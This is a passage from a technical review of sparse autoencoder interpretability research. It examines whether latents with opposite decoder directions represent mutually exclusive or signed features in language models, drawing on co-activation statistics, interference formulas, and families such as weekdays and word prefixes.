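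A general but hard-to-name property could produce similar results if it happened to separate the two topics in each text. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule this out. On either explanation, the pair doesn't fit the simple picture of packing, in which each direction represents a fixed feature, because neither "casino" nor "healthcare" has a permanent place on this axis.

### A pair that follows the model's uncertainty

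Latents 13748 and 14325 at layer 25 have a more stable meaning. Their combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which is low when one next token is almost certain and high when many are plausible.

The two latents lie largely in directions with little direct effect on the choice of token. The unembedding matrix converts the model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token, and some directions barely affect these scores. Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Only 0.4% of latents exceeded their threshold of 0.2, but three-quarters of those were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE.

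Such a direction can still change the entropy through RMSNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size before the unembedding. A large component in a direction with no direct effect on the token scores increases the vector's length, so RMSNorm shrinks the other components. The token scores then move closer together, and the entropy rises.

To test this mechanism, Sun and colleagues set the activation along the pair's direction to the constant value in the SAE's decoder bias. This lowered the entropy, as expected if the model uses that component to flatten its predictions. The effect was much smaller when they held the RMSNorm scaling fixed. Latent 14325 had a far larger effect than 50 randomly chosen latents, but some other latents in the same weak directions had almost no effect.

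This pair is the best example of two latents representing one signed quantity. The model's uncertainty varies from token to token, and there is no obvious sense in which it is absent. The two latents cover values on opposite sides of the SAE's reference point.

### One line, two latents

Sun and colleagues interpret dense pairs in general as two latents that the SAE uses to represent a line. Dorrell derived this split of a signed quantity. Two latents are enough even if some values form a separate cluster far from the rest.

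Sun and colleagues found that a group of very frequent latents have directions closely aligned with the decoder bias, which fits this account. If a quantity is usually far from zero, the bias can supply its typical value, and one latent can add to that value while the other subtracts from it, depending on the token. The two latents would then represent values above and below the typical one, rather than two concepts with opposite meanings.

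Other dense latents seem to represent quantities or two-way distinctions that apply to almost every token. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input. Sun and colleagues found these by correlating the distances with the activation along each latent's decoder direction, including values too low for the latent to fire. In one pair at layer 2, latent 15089 fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while the other fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

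High firing rates make it less plausible that a pair of latents represents two unrelated packed features. Suppose each latent fires on 30% of tokens, and they never fire together. Two packed features would then have to cover 60% of tokens without ever coinciding. The most natural candidates are two sides of the same distinction, such as function words and other words. If every token falls on one side or the other, packing two features differs little from splitting one.

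The loss calculation still allows frequent features to be packed. High firing rates count against packing only because unrelated features this common would normally fire at the same time.

Low-L0 mixing also probably doesn't explain most of these pairs, because it usually gives a latent only a partial negative component of another feature, while these directions are almost exactly opposite. One antipodal pair lies close to the direction in which the activations vary most. When Sun and colleagues changed the SAE's L0 and dictionary size at layer 12, latents along this direction persisted, and their number did not increase much.

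Dorrell reports that the dense pairs found by Sun and colleagues disappear in SAEs with AbsoluteTopK, which allows negative codes. Wieciech and colleagues calculated how much signal is lost by merging two mutually exclusive directions with cosine c into one latent. If both directions are equally important and c is not positive, the best single direction loses an average of (1 + c)/2 of their signal. The loss is 2.5% at a cosine of −0.95 and 50% for perpendicular directions.

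But packed features would merge as well. A better test would be to plot the distribution of activations along the axis. If two packed features are both absent on many tokens, those tokens should cluster around one middle value, with some noise from other features. A dense signed quantity is more likely to vary smoothly through the middle. A sparse signed quantity would also produce a cluster, so this test works only for dense pairs.

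The evidence for splitting is strong for the entropy pair and good for position, but it doesn't cover every pair. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some combine many sparse features into a noisy signal. Most of their detailed analysis covers a single language model.

An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025), also found that dense latents tend to form nearly antipodal pairs. All three researchers later worked on the larger study, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

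### Antonyms

A 2025 study tested whether latents with opposite meanings have opposite directions in Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It used the latents' automatic labels to find 20 pairs of opposite concepts, such as "happy" and "sad". If several latents matched a concept, it compared all the combinations.

In both layers, the average cosine between antonyms was close to the average for 20 random pairs of latents, for both encoder and decoder directions. A few pairs had unusual cosines, but antonyms did not tend to point in opposite directions.

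A small steering experiment gave a similar result for "happy" and "sad". The researchers asked the model "How are you?" and subtracted the "happy" direction from its activations while it answered. If the two latents were opposite ends of one axis, the subtraction should have made the answers sadder. A language model judged 2 of the 20 answers sadder, 3 happier, and 15 unchanged.

These findings are evidence against a general rule that antonyms have opposite directions. They are weak evidence about packing, because antonyms are not necessarily mutually exclusive. The phrase "happy or sad" contains both words, and at the second word the model may still represent the first. Antonyms also tend to appear in similar contexts. If the latents for "happy" and "sad" both contain a component for emotion, this would raise their cosine similarity.

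Even mutually exclusive features don't have to point in opposite directions, as the loss calculation showed. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to choose pairs by how often they fire together instead of by what they mean.

The sample is also small. If one antonym pair in ten had opposite directions, a random sample of 20 pairs would include none of them about 12% of the time. Averages could also hide such a minority.

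### The most opposite latents

The same researchers also searched the dictionaries for the most opposite decoder directions. Many of the pairs they found have cosines close to −1, but their labels have little in common:

| Layer | Cosine | Label of one latent | Label of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in titles and phrases | Questions and conversions involving measurements |
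| 10 | −0.962 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies and their influence on life |
| 20 | −0.992 | The beginning of a text | Technical jargon and programming terms |
| 20 | −0.990 | The beginning of a document | Verbs, often in medical or technical contexts |
| 20 | −0.975 | Names of people and entities | Structured data or identifiers |

The tenth most opposite pair still had a cosine of −0.92 at layer 10 and −0.96 at layer 20, so these are not isolated cases. The tenth most aligned pair had cosines of 0.87 and 0.75 at the same layers. Nearly identical latents would be redundant in an SAE, which may explain part of the difference.

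Opposite pairs of latents initially look like a result of packing, which depends on how rarely two features occur together and not on what they mean. For example, "sports injuries" and "celestial bodies" would make a good pair because they rarely occur together.

However, the labels are weak evidence for this. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain latent 7541 from examples of text on which it fires. The explanations were specific when the examples came from a single document, such as references to one rock band or one series of books, but vague when the examples came from different documents, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". An automatic label for such a latent therefore depends heavily on which examples the labelling model is given, and two ends of the same axis could easily receive labels that seem unrelated.

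Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that an SAE's average interpretability score over a random sample of latents can hide a few that fire often but are hard to interpret, since each latent counts equally. They therefore explored weighting the score by firing rate. Labels are likely to be least informative for the kind of latent that tends to have an opposite partner.

The study did not report firing rates, but the pairs in the table may well be dense latents. The SAEs come from the same collection in which Sun and colleagues found dense pairs, and the cosines are as extreme as theirs. Two of the labels at layer 20 refer to the beginning of a text or document, which would fit latents that track position. But the pairs Sun and colleagues describe in detail are in other layers, so their examples can't confirm that the pairs in the table are dense.

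The inference is also weak because most latents with opposite partners may not be dense, even though dense latents usually have opposite partners. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with about 100 dense ones has more than 16,000 others. If only 1% of these had an opposite partner, there would be about 160 such latents, more than the number of dense ones. Looking up the firing rates of the pairs in the table would resolve this.

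### Pairs of sparse latents

Sparse latents are a better test of packing, because two unrelated features can easily be mutually exclusive when both are rare. The studies of dense latents provide little information about sparse ones. In the SAEs that Sun and colleagues examined, the antipodality score is generally lower for latents that fire less often, but they did not investigate which sparse latents have opposite partners or how often a latent and its partner fire together.

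Wieciech and colleagues come closest to testing what such pairs mean. In a blinded review, they rarely found nameable opposites at the two ends of a signed latent, or in nearly antipodal pairs of latents from SAEs with non-negative codes. This agrees with the unrelated labels in Gemma Scope. The result is consistent with the packing of unrelated features into opposite directions, but also with signed quantities that are poorly understood.

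The signed SAEs in the same study give examples of features that share an axis. At an L0 of 64, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384 fires on 0.4% of tokens, so most latents are sparse. One latent for the attention output of Pythia-1B takes opposite signs on the phrase "Parent Revolution" and on tokens related to media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Both topics are narrow, and they have no obvious opposition. Either the language model or the SAE may have put them on one axis.

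*AbsTopK* reports a clearer opposition, in which a single signed latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differ only in that word. The result could reflect a signed gender axis or two mutually exclusive word features packed in opposite directions. *AbsTopK* argues that a non-negative SAE must either split the axis into two latents or lose one side, but this example doesn't show how such an SAE would divide it.

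Finding few sparse antipodal latents would not rule out packing. The silent matches in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* suggest that an SAE may lack a clear latent for one side of a packed pair.

All of these results on sparse latents come from language models, so they leave open whether SAEs for vision models contain similar pairs. For language models, the most useful missing measurement is a list of pairs of sparse latents with opposite decoder directions, with each latent's firing rate and how often the pair fires on the same token. The list would have to include pairs whose encoder directions are not opposite, because when they are, the SAE's thresholds can prevent the two latents from firing together even if the model's features sometimes occur on the same token.

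## Whether overlap follows co-activation across a whole dictionary

Gurnee and colleagues applied the idea of harmless overlap to neurons before SAEs became the usual tool. They had n-grams in mind, which exclude each other because two different three-token sequences can't end at the same position in a text. Costa and Tolooshams cite their work for the observation that features can overlap with little interference if they are sparse or weakly correlated.

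An SAE allows a broader test because it supplies a direction and a firing record for every latent. If the interference argument holds for whole dictionaries, the cosine between two latents' directions should vary with their co-activation across all pairs, not just in a few striking ones.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other, even if the SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. The proof compares latents from two SAEs, but examples within one SAE are easy to construct. If an SAE splits a feature into one latent for English text and another for French text, the two can have a cosine of 1 and never fire together. Two latents with perpendicular directions can also fire on exactly the same tokens. Any relation between cosine and co-activation in a trained dictionary must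 therefore come from the model's activations or from the SAE's training.

### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams combine overlap and use in one number, the effective interference of two latents:

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ] = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are unit-length decoder directions, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the latents' activations. The factor ρ is the cosine between the two directions, π is the share of tokens on which both latents fire, and M is the average product of their activations on those tokens.

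The formula comes from the average squared length of the SAE's reconstruction, which equals the sum of the latents' separate contributions plus 2Iᵢⱼ for every pair of latents. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values of Iᵢⱼ constructive and negative values destructive. These terms describe only how two contributions combine, since a longer reconstruction can be better or worse.

Four invented pairs show how the factors trade off:

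| Pair | Cosine | Tokens with both active | Average product | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly opposite, never together | −0.9 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Nearly opposite, rarely together | −0.9 | 0.01% | 4 | −0.00036 |
| Slight overlap, often together | 0.1 | 2% | 4 | 0.008 |
| Slight overlap, rarely but strongly together | 0.1 | 0.1% | 80 | 0.008 |

The slight overlap in the third row has over 20 times the effect of the near-opposition in the second. But effective interference is zero for every exclusive pair, whatever its cosine, so it can identify harmless overlap without showing where exclusive latents point.

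### Experiments on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each had 16,384 latents, with about 40 active per token, and was trained on 200 million tokens. In the most constrained version, which they call tied, each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector and there is no encoder bias. Other versions add a bias, let the encoder vector change length, or let it point in any direction.

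For the constrained SAEs, the total squared cosine across the dictionary rose during training, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. The directions overlapped more, but the overlap had less effect because a growing share of it was between latents that rarely fire together or fire weakly when they do. This pattern held across three training runs.

A short calculation explains it. Suppose exactly two latents are active on a token. In the tied SAE, one training step of size η changes their cosine from ρ to approximately

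ρ − 2ηρ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²

The step moves the cosine towards zero, whether it starts positive or negative. It happens only on tokens where both latents are active, so it doesn't affect pairs that never co-activate. The proof covers a single token with two active latents, but the experiments show the same tendency with 40 active latents.

In the tied SAEs, pairs of latents with high strength-weighted co-activation have cosines near zero or slightly below. Some such pairs have positive cosines when the SAE has a bias, an adjustable encoder length or a free encoder direction. The bias subtracts the average false signal from overlapping latents, as in the toy model, and a free encoder direction can rotate away from the other latent's decoder direction.

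Most SAEs that researchers use have free encoders, and in these SAEs some features that fire together also overlap. In the free-encoder versions, positive and negative interference, ignoring sign, totaled 40% to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and net interference was positive, at about 15% to 25%. Freeing the encoder also improved reconstruction, reducing unexplained variance from 11.8% to 8.3% for TopK SAEs. Public SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern, generally with more interference.

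These results support the weaker claim that training reduces overlap where it has an effect and leaves it in place elsewhere. They don't show that mutually exclusive latents point in opposite directions, because training can stop pushing their cosine similarity towards zero without pushing it towards −1. Squaring the cosines also removes the sign, so the growing overlap could be positive or negative.

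The angle between two latents depends partly on the design of the SAE. All the SAEs were trained on activations from the same layer of Pythia, yet frequently co-active latents had cosines near zero with one kind of encoder and above zero with another. The results therefore don't establish how Pythia arranges its own features.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar observation about a different method of extracting features. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they do not co-activate. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) encourages this during training by penalizing similarity between dictionary entries that are active on the same input. The penalty applies only to cosines above a threshold of at least zero, so opposite directions incur none. In a dictionary trained this way, a link between overlap and co-activation would partly result from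 the penalty.

### Latents that fire in the same documents

The strongest statistical evidence that geometry follows co-occurrence comes from Li and colleagues. They recorded which latents of a Gemma Scope SAE fired in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents, then grouped latents that tended to fire together, without using the decoder directions. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third group mostly separated short messages and dialogue from long scientific papers within the English text.

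Two tests compared these groups with the geometry:

- Li and colleagues grouped the latents again by decoder cosine alone. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above what randomly reassigned labels gave.
- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its decoder direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

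Chance can't explain either result. But the number of standard deviations measures how certain we can be that a relation exists, not how strong it is. With 16,000 latents, even a modest relation can be many standard deviations from chance.

The result confirms that latents used in the same kinds of text have similar directions, but it also leaves open whether latents used in different kinds of text have opposite ones. For example, a latent for code and one for English dialogue seldom fire in the same block. If their cosine were 0 and cosines within each group were slightly positive, the clustering would still find two groups.

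The SAE may cause part of the similarity. Its L0 is 41, far below the roughly 200 that worked best for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and an L0 that is too low makes the latents of co-occurring features more similar.

### Latents that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted co-activation on single tokens instead of in blocks. They used SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 latents, for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and several Gemma Scope SAEs. For each pair of latents, they compared the observed number of co-activations with the number expected if the two were independent.

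The observed counts varied more than independence predicts, so latents are not independent. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, which makes them at least candidates for anti-correlation. Some pairs fired together more often than expected, but these became less common in larger SAEs.

The sample size limits what can be inferred from the low counts. The GPT-2 sample contained about 2 million tokens, with roughly 30 latents active on each. In the largest SAE, the average latent therefore fires on 0.06% of tokens. If two such latents were independent, they would fire together only 0.8 times in the whole sample, so a count of zero would be normal. Clarke and colleagues also ignored GPT-2 activations below 1.5 to reduce noise, which excludes any co-activation in which either latent fires weakly.

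Their case studies show that latents that seem mutually exclusive can fire together. A group of latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the token "of" in phrases about quantity. One latent is active in all of these phrases, and others respond to "one of", "some of" or "all of". The "some" and "all" latents are both active in phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of". The phrase describes a smaller quantity when the "some" latent is stronger and a larger quantity when the "all" latent is stronger.

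The mixing also depends on the SAE. The case study used an SAE with an L0 of about 80. Clarke and colleagues found a similar group in an SAE with an L0 of 22, where the latents separated the phrases more sharply. Two latents can therefore look more exclusive in one SAE than in another, even with the same language model and text.

### Cosines compared with random directions

A simple way to look for structure in a dictionary is to find each latent's nearest neighbour, the latent with the highest cosine to it. The typical size of the cosine between random directions in D dimensions is proportional to 1/√D, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for SAEs on synthetic data, notes. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, these cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Among 16,384 random directions, a direction's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.08 with it, and its most opposite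 direction about −0.08.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured nearest-neighbour cosines in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. The cosines were much higher than for random directions, but few latents had a nearly identical neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In one SAE with about 262,000 latents, every one of those neighbours was dead across more than 250 million tokens. Dead latents never co-activate with anything, so a search for extreme cosines must exclude them.

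Michaud and colleagues measured each latent's most similar neighbour to find out whether SAEs use many latents to represent a single multi-dimensional feature. The distribution of each latent's most negative cosine would be more useful for testing exclusion. The overlap measure in *SynthSAEBench* does not provide this distribution, because it averages each direction's largest absolute cosine and so treats aligned and opposite neighbours alike.

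The same study suggests another source of opposite latents. In toy experiments on features that vary in both strength and direction, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think these latents are probably opposite pairs, one pair per dimension. A feature that occupies a plane would then produce two opposite pairs, even if the network had not packed any exclusive features together.

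### Why most exclusive pairs can't be opposite

Geometry limits how far the prediction can extend. For N directions of length 1, the squared length of their sum is N plus the cosines of all ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least

−1/(N − 1)

With 16,384 latents, this is −0.00006. In the Pythia SAEs with 40 active latents, the average pair fires together on about 6 tokens in a million, so almost all pairs co-activate very rarely, and these pairs can't all have clearly negative cosines.

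Individual latents face a similar limit. Suppose k latents each have a cosine of −c with the same latent. The average cosine among those k latents is then at least

(kc² − 1)/(k − 1)

If 100 latents each have a cosine of −0.5 with the same partner, their average cosine with one another is at least 0.24. This positive overlap would increase reconstruction error for mutually exclusive features.

We therefore can't predict, in general, that two latents have opposite directions because they rarely fire together. But latents that do have opposite directions should fire together less often than comparable latents with perpendicular directions.

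### Similar directions on separate tokens

Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of this kind, although it studies aligned latents. They sampled pairs of latents from five collections of SAEs, using only latents that fired at least 20 times. For each pair with a cosine of at least 0.7, they chose a comparison pair from the same SAE with a cosine below 0.3 and similar firing counts. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in each SAE.

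| Tokens on which the two latents fire | Cosine of 0.7 or more | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| One latent's tokens mostly within the other's | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Nearly the same | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partly shared | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Latents with similar directions fire on the same tokens far more often than latents with dissimilar directions. Firing rates can't explain the difference because the two groups of pairs have similar firing counts. This supports the idea that latents that fire together on single tokens tend to have similar directions. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in longer blocks of tokens.

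Zhang and Wang count two latents as largely separate if they share at most 10% of the tokens on which either fires, and at most 20% of each latent's own tokens. Unrelated latents normally meet this definition. For example, two independent latents that each fire on 1% of tokens share only about 0.5% of the tokens on which either fires. The 80% in the last column is therefore not evidence of exclusion. The group below 0.3 also combines perpendicular and opposite pairs.

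The aligned pairs that fire on separate tokens are more informative. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "they" and a latent for "he" or "she" have a cosine of 0.76 but never fired together in a new sample of text. Since the two words can't be the same token, the interference argument would favour a cosine of zero or less. A shared component for third-person pronouns could explain the similarity, but the pair is still an exception to any rule that exclusive latents avoid positive overlap.

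A second pair of latents fires mostly on separate tokens but still co-activates more often than chance, which shows why separate firing and exclusion need different measures. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and their cosine is 0.74. In 192 short texts they fired 316 and 57 times, including 7 times together, so both fired on only 2% of the tokens where either did. The texts contained at most 24,576 tokens in total. At that length, independent latents with these counts would fire together about 0.7 times, or 1.5 times if the texts averaged half the maximum length.

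Zhang and Wang then added each direction separately to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Each addition raised the probability of "aim" as the next word by a similar amount. The two latents appear to write much the same information in different grammatical contexts. When an SAE splits a direction between contexts in this way, the resulting latents overlap positively without co-activating, even though the model can have only one feature.

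### How many tokens a test needs

If two latents never fire together in a sample, that is evidence that they exclude each other only if the sample is large enough that independent latents would fire together several times. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together on average once in 100 million tokens, and a sample of that size would have a 37% chance of containing no such token.

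The table shows how much text is needed before a co-activation count of zero is informative. For a pair chosen in advance, a sample with three expected coincidences leaves a 5% chance that two independent latents never fire together. A search through all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs about 19 expected coincidences per pair, so that on average fewer than one independent pair has a count of zero by chance.

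| Firing rate of each latent | Tokens per expected coincidence | Tokens to test one chosen pair | Tokens to search all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 190,000 |
| 1 in 400 | 160,000 | 480,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 19 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 300 million | 1.9 billion |

These figures hold only if every token is a separate observation. But a latent may fire many times in one document and not at all in the next thousand, so the real requirement is higher. Suvorikova and colleagues account for this by resampling whole documents instead of tokens. In one of their simulations, the intervals were still too narrow because a few rare documents strongly influenced the result.

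Pooling pairs makes the problem much easier. Suppose a dictionary contains 1,000 nearly opposite pairs whose latents each fire on one token in 10,000. If the latents fire independently, each pair should fire together 0.1 times on average in 10 million tokens, which is too few to test any pair alone. The expected total across all the pairs is 100, so an observed total of 50 would be strong evidence that opposite latents fire together less often than chance.

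### A fair test

A test of the cost argument across a whole dictionary would need to separate exclusion from firing rates, topics and the design of the SAE. It could proceed as follows:

1. Remove dead latents and those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Otherwise the dense antipodal pairs that Sun and colleagues found could dominate the result.
2. For each remaining latent, find the one with the most negative decoder cosine. Then choose a control from the same SAE with a cosine near zero and a similar firing rate.
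3. Set aside pairs whose encoder directions and thresholds make joint firing impossible.
4. Count co-activations on single tokens, and compare the pooled totals for opposite pairs and controls.
5. Repeat the count after shuffling each latent's activations across all tokens, and again after shuffling them only within documents.
6. Repeat everything for SAEs with several L0 values and several random starting points.

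Matching firing rates matters because overlap varies with how heavily the SAE uses a latent. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. In the typical SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many closely aligned partners as the average active latent. Without matching, a comparison of cosines could reflect differences in use instead of which latents exclude each other.

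Shuffling across all text keeps the firing rates but removes topics, so a latent for code and one for poetry would look mutually exclusive by comparison. Shuffling within documents keeps the topics, so if opposite latents still fire together less often than in this baseline, they exclude each other within the same text. With a TopK encoder, the shuffling should also preserve the number of active latents per token. A fixed limit of 40 lowers the average co-activation rate by about 2.5% compared with independence, because each active latent takes one of the 40 places.

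Comparing SAEs at several values of L0, the number of active latents, would reveal negative cosines that come from mixing. When Costa and Tolooshams increased L0 in their SAEs, the average absolute cosine generally fell in the versions with a bias, an adjustable encoder length or a free encoder.

SAEs often learn different dictionaries from the same activations, so an opposite pair that appears in a single training run is weak evidence about the language model. Costa and Tolooshams measured the share of latents that had a close match, with a cosine above 0.9, in another run. It was 25% for the most consistent type of SAE, 9% for TopK and 3% for the least consistent.

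If the network packs mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, pairs of opposite features should co-activate less often than their controls and recur across runs. Pairs that come from splitting one quantity into two features would show the same pattern, so the test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

No published study appears to have run the complete test. Clarke and colleagues report counts on single tokens, Li and colleagues provide a randomised baseline, and Zhang and Wang match firing counts, but none of these comparisons isolates opposite pairs of sparse latents. Much of the material needed for the test is already public. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope includes SAEs with about 16,000 latents and L0 values from 22 to 445.

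## How families of exclusive concepts are arranged

Some concepts exclude each other by definition. A token can name only one day of the week, and a word can begin with only one pair of letters. Researchers therefore know which features in these families should be mutually exclusive before they count any co-activations. But "Monday" and "Thursday" are also both weekdays, and if a network represents that fact with a separate direction, the directions for both words will have a component along it. Exclusion allows the two words' directions to be opposite, while the shared component raises their cosine similarity. Studies of weekdays, spelling and word categories suggest that shared meaning usually has the larger effect.

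### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekdays in order around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The months form a similar circle in both models. The search had three steps:

1. Link any two SAE latents whose decoder directions have a cosine above some threshold, and treat each connected set of latents as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, another way of grouping by similarity.
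2. Reconstruct the model's activations using only the latents in one cluster.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the reconstructions and look for shapes such as circles.

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle around the origin, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity is −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. Each day therefore overlaps strongly with two others and is nearly opposite two more, but none has an exact opposite because seven is odd. Twelve months spaced evenly on a circle do have exact opposites, six months apart.

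These cosines apply only if the directions have no shared component. Engels and colleagues found the circle in the second and third principal components. The first is an "intensity" direction that sets the radius of the circle, so they suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. If the tip of the cone is at the origin, every weekday has the same component along its axis. Let this component make up a share w of each direction's squared length. Two days with a cosine of c on the circle then have a total cosine of

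w + (1 − w)c

| Steps between two days | No shared component | Shared component of 20% | Shared component of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.52 | 0.05 |

All pairs overlap positively once the shared component exceeds 47%. The circle in the second and third components looks the same at every value of w, so we can't tell from it whether Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions.

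The search is also more likely to find families with positive overlap. Monday and Thursday can end up in the same cluster because Tuesday and Wednesday link them. Two antipodal latents with no others between them would fall into separate clusters, so the search would miss the pair. Engels and colleagues then ranked the clusters by how poorly they can be described using separate lower-dimensional features. A family in which each exclusive member has its own direction, such as breeds of dog, counts as a mixture of features that never occur together, so it should rank low. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th and the months 28th.

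The packing argument would not specifically predict a circle. Seven exclusive features with graded values fit into four dimensions with no positive overlap, whereas neighbours on the circle overlap by at least 0.62. As with the bag-of-words months, exclusion also can't explain the order. The order could come from co-occurrence in longer passages or from a task that uses it.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circular order of the days to calculate, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, while random guessing would give 7. The researchers then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. These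 two models therefore use the angle to calculate. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, so its circle must have some other cause or use.

The weekdays may not exclude each other inside these models. In the arithmetic prompts, the model copies the starting day to the final token, where it also has to produce the answer, so one activation vector may have to represent two days. Engels and colleagues also found that in Mistral, phrases for the very early or very late part of a day lie closer to the previous or next day on the circle. An on/off feature for each day would not produce these intermediate positions unless two of them could be partly active together.

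### Words that begin with "a"

Word prefixes form a family with more members and no obvious circular order. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They embedded 200,000 common words one at a time. For each of 23 prefixes that begin with "a", they picked the latent that best detected it.

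The 22 two-letter prefixes, such as "ab" and "ap", are mutually exclusive, but the remaining prefix, "a", includes every word they cover. The same latent was the best detector for both "ac" and "ak", so the 23 prefixes give 22 different latents and 231 pairs. In 210 of the pairs, both latents stand for two-letter prefixes, so their categories are exclusive. The other 21 pair the "a" latent with a latent for a two-letter prefix.

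The table shows the median cosine for two SAEs trained on Gemini Embedding 2:

| Latents in the SAE | Active latents per text | Median cosine over 231 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 64 | 0.144 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.008 |

Cosines between random directions in this model's 3,072 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.018. The typical pair therefore overlaps clearly in the smaller SAE and is about perpendicular in the larger one, and it is not close to opposite in either.

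But the median can't rule out packing. The 21 latents for two-letter prefixes could form at most ten antipodal pairs. Even then, the other 200 exclusive pairs could all be perpendicular, and the median would be close to 0, as in the larger SAE. A better measure would be the most negative cosine of each latent. The colour scale in the paper's plot of all the cosines runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and the caption mentions values outside this range only for the comparison of each latent with itself. This suggests no pair was close to −1.

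### Why siblings overlap in small dictionaries

Peng and colleagues attribute the positive overlap to how an SAE divides a family when it has too few latents or too few active at once. They describe the decoder directions of smaller SAEs as mixtures of directions from the largest SAE. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the direction for "ab" contains 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction and 0.36 times its "a" direction. The direction for "ap" contains 0.84 times the largest SAE's "ap" direction and 0.34 times its "a" direction. If the largest SAE's directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the shared "a" component alone gives an overlap of 0.36 × 0.34 = 0.12.

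This is the absorption seen earlier with "dog" and "labrador". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent fires on only 24% of words that begin with "ab", because the more specific latent also represents the shared letter. In the largest SAE, the "a" latent fires on 95% of these words. The specific latents no longer need to contain the parent direction, and their overlap nearly disappears.

The two SAEs in the table differ in both width and number of active latents, so the comparison does not show which reduced the cosine. Another experiment points to the number of active latents. The "a" latent lost many of its words at intermediate widths when the smaller SAEs had 32 or 64 active latents, but not when they had 128. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 makes latents absorb parts of features that occur together.

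A larger dictionary does not settle every angle, however. Suppose a parent feature with direction p is always active when its child, with direction c, is active. Peng and colleagues point out that the same activations have more than one description. With x and y for the values of parent and child, and any λ of 0 or more,

xp + yc = (x + λy)p + y(c − λp)

Both descriptions use the same number of active latents, and their latents fire on the same inputs, but the angles between the latents differ. If the parent and two children are perpendicular with length 1, the new child directions have a cosine of λ²/(1 + λ²) with each other and −λ/√(1 + λ²) with the parent. At λ = 0.5, these are 0.20 and −0.45. A child latent can therefore have a clearly negative cosine with its parent, even though the parent fires whenever the child does. The latents for two exclusive siblings can also have a positive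 cosine when the network stores the siblings along perpendicular directions.

The prefix experiment also has limited relevance to language models that process text token by token. The prefixes are exclusive when each input is one word, but the SAEs were trained on about 90 million texts. Many of those texts contain several of the prefixes, so the features may well occur together in them.

### Subtracting the parent

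Whether sibling concepts point away from each other depends on the point from which their directions are measured. Studies of word categories sometimes describe siblings this way, even though the same siblings overlap positively in the model.

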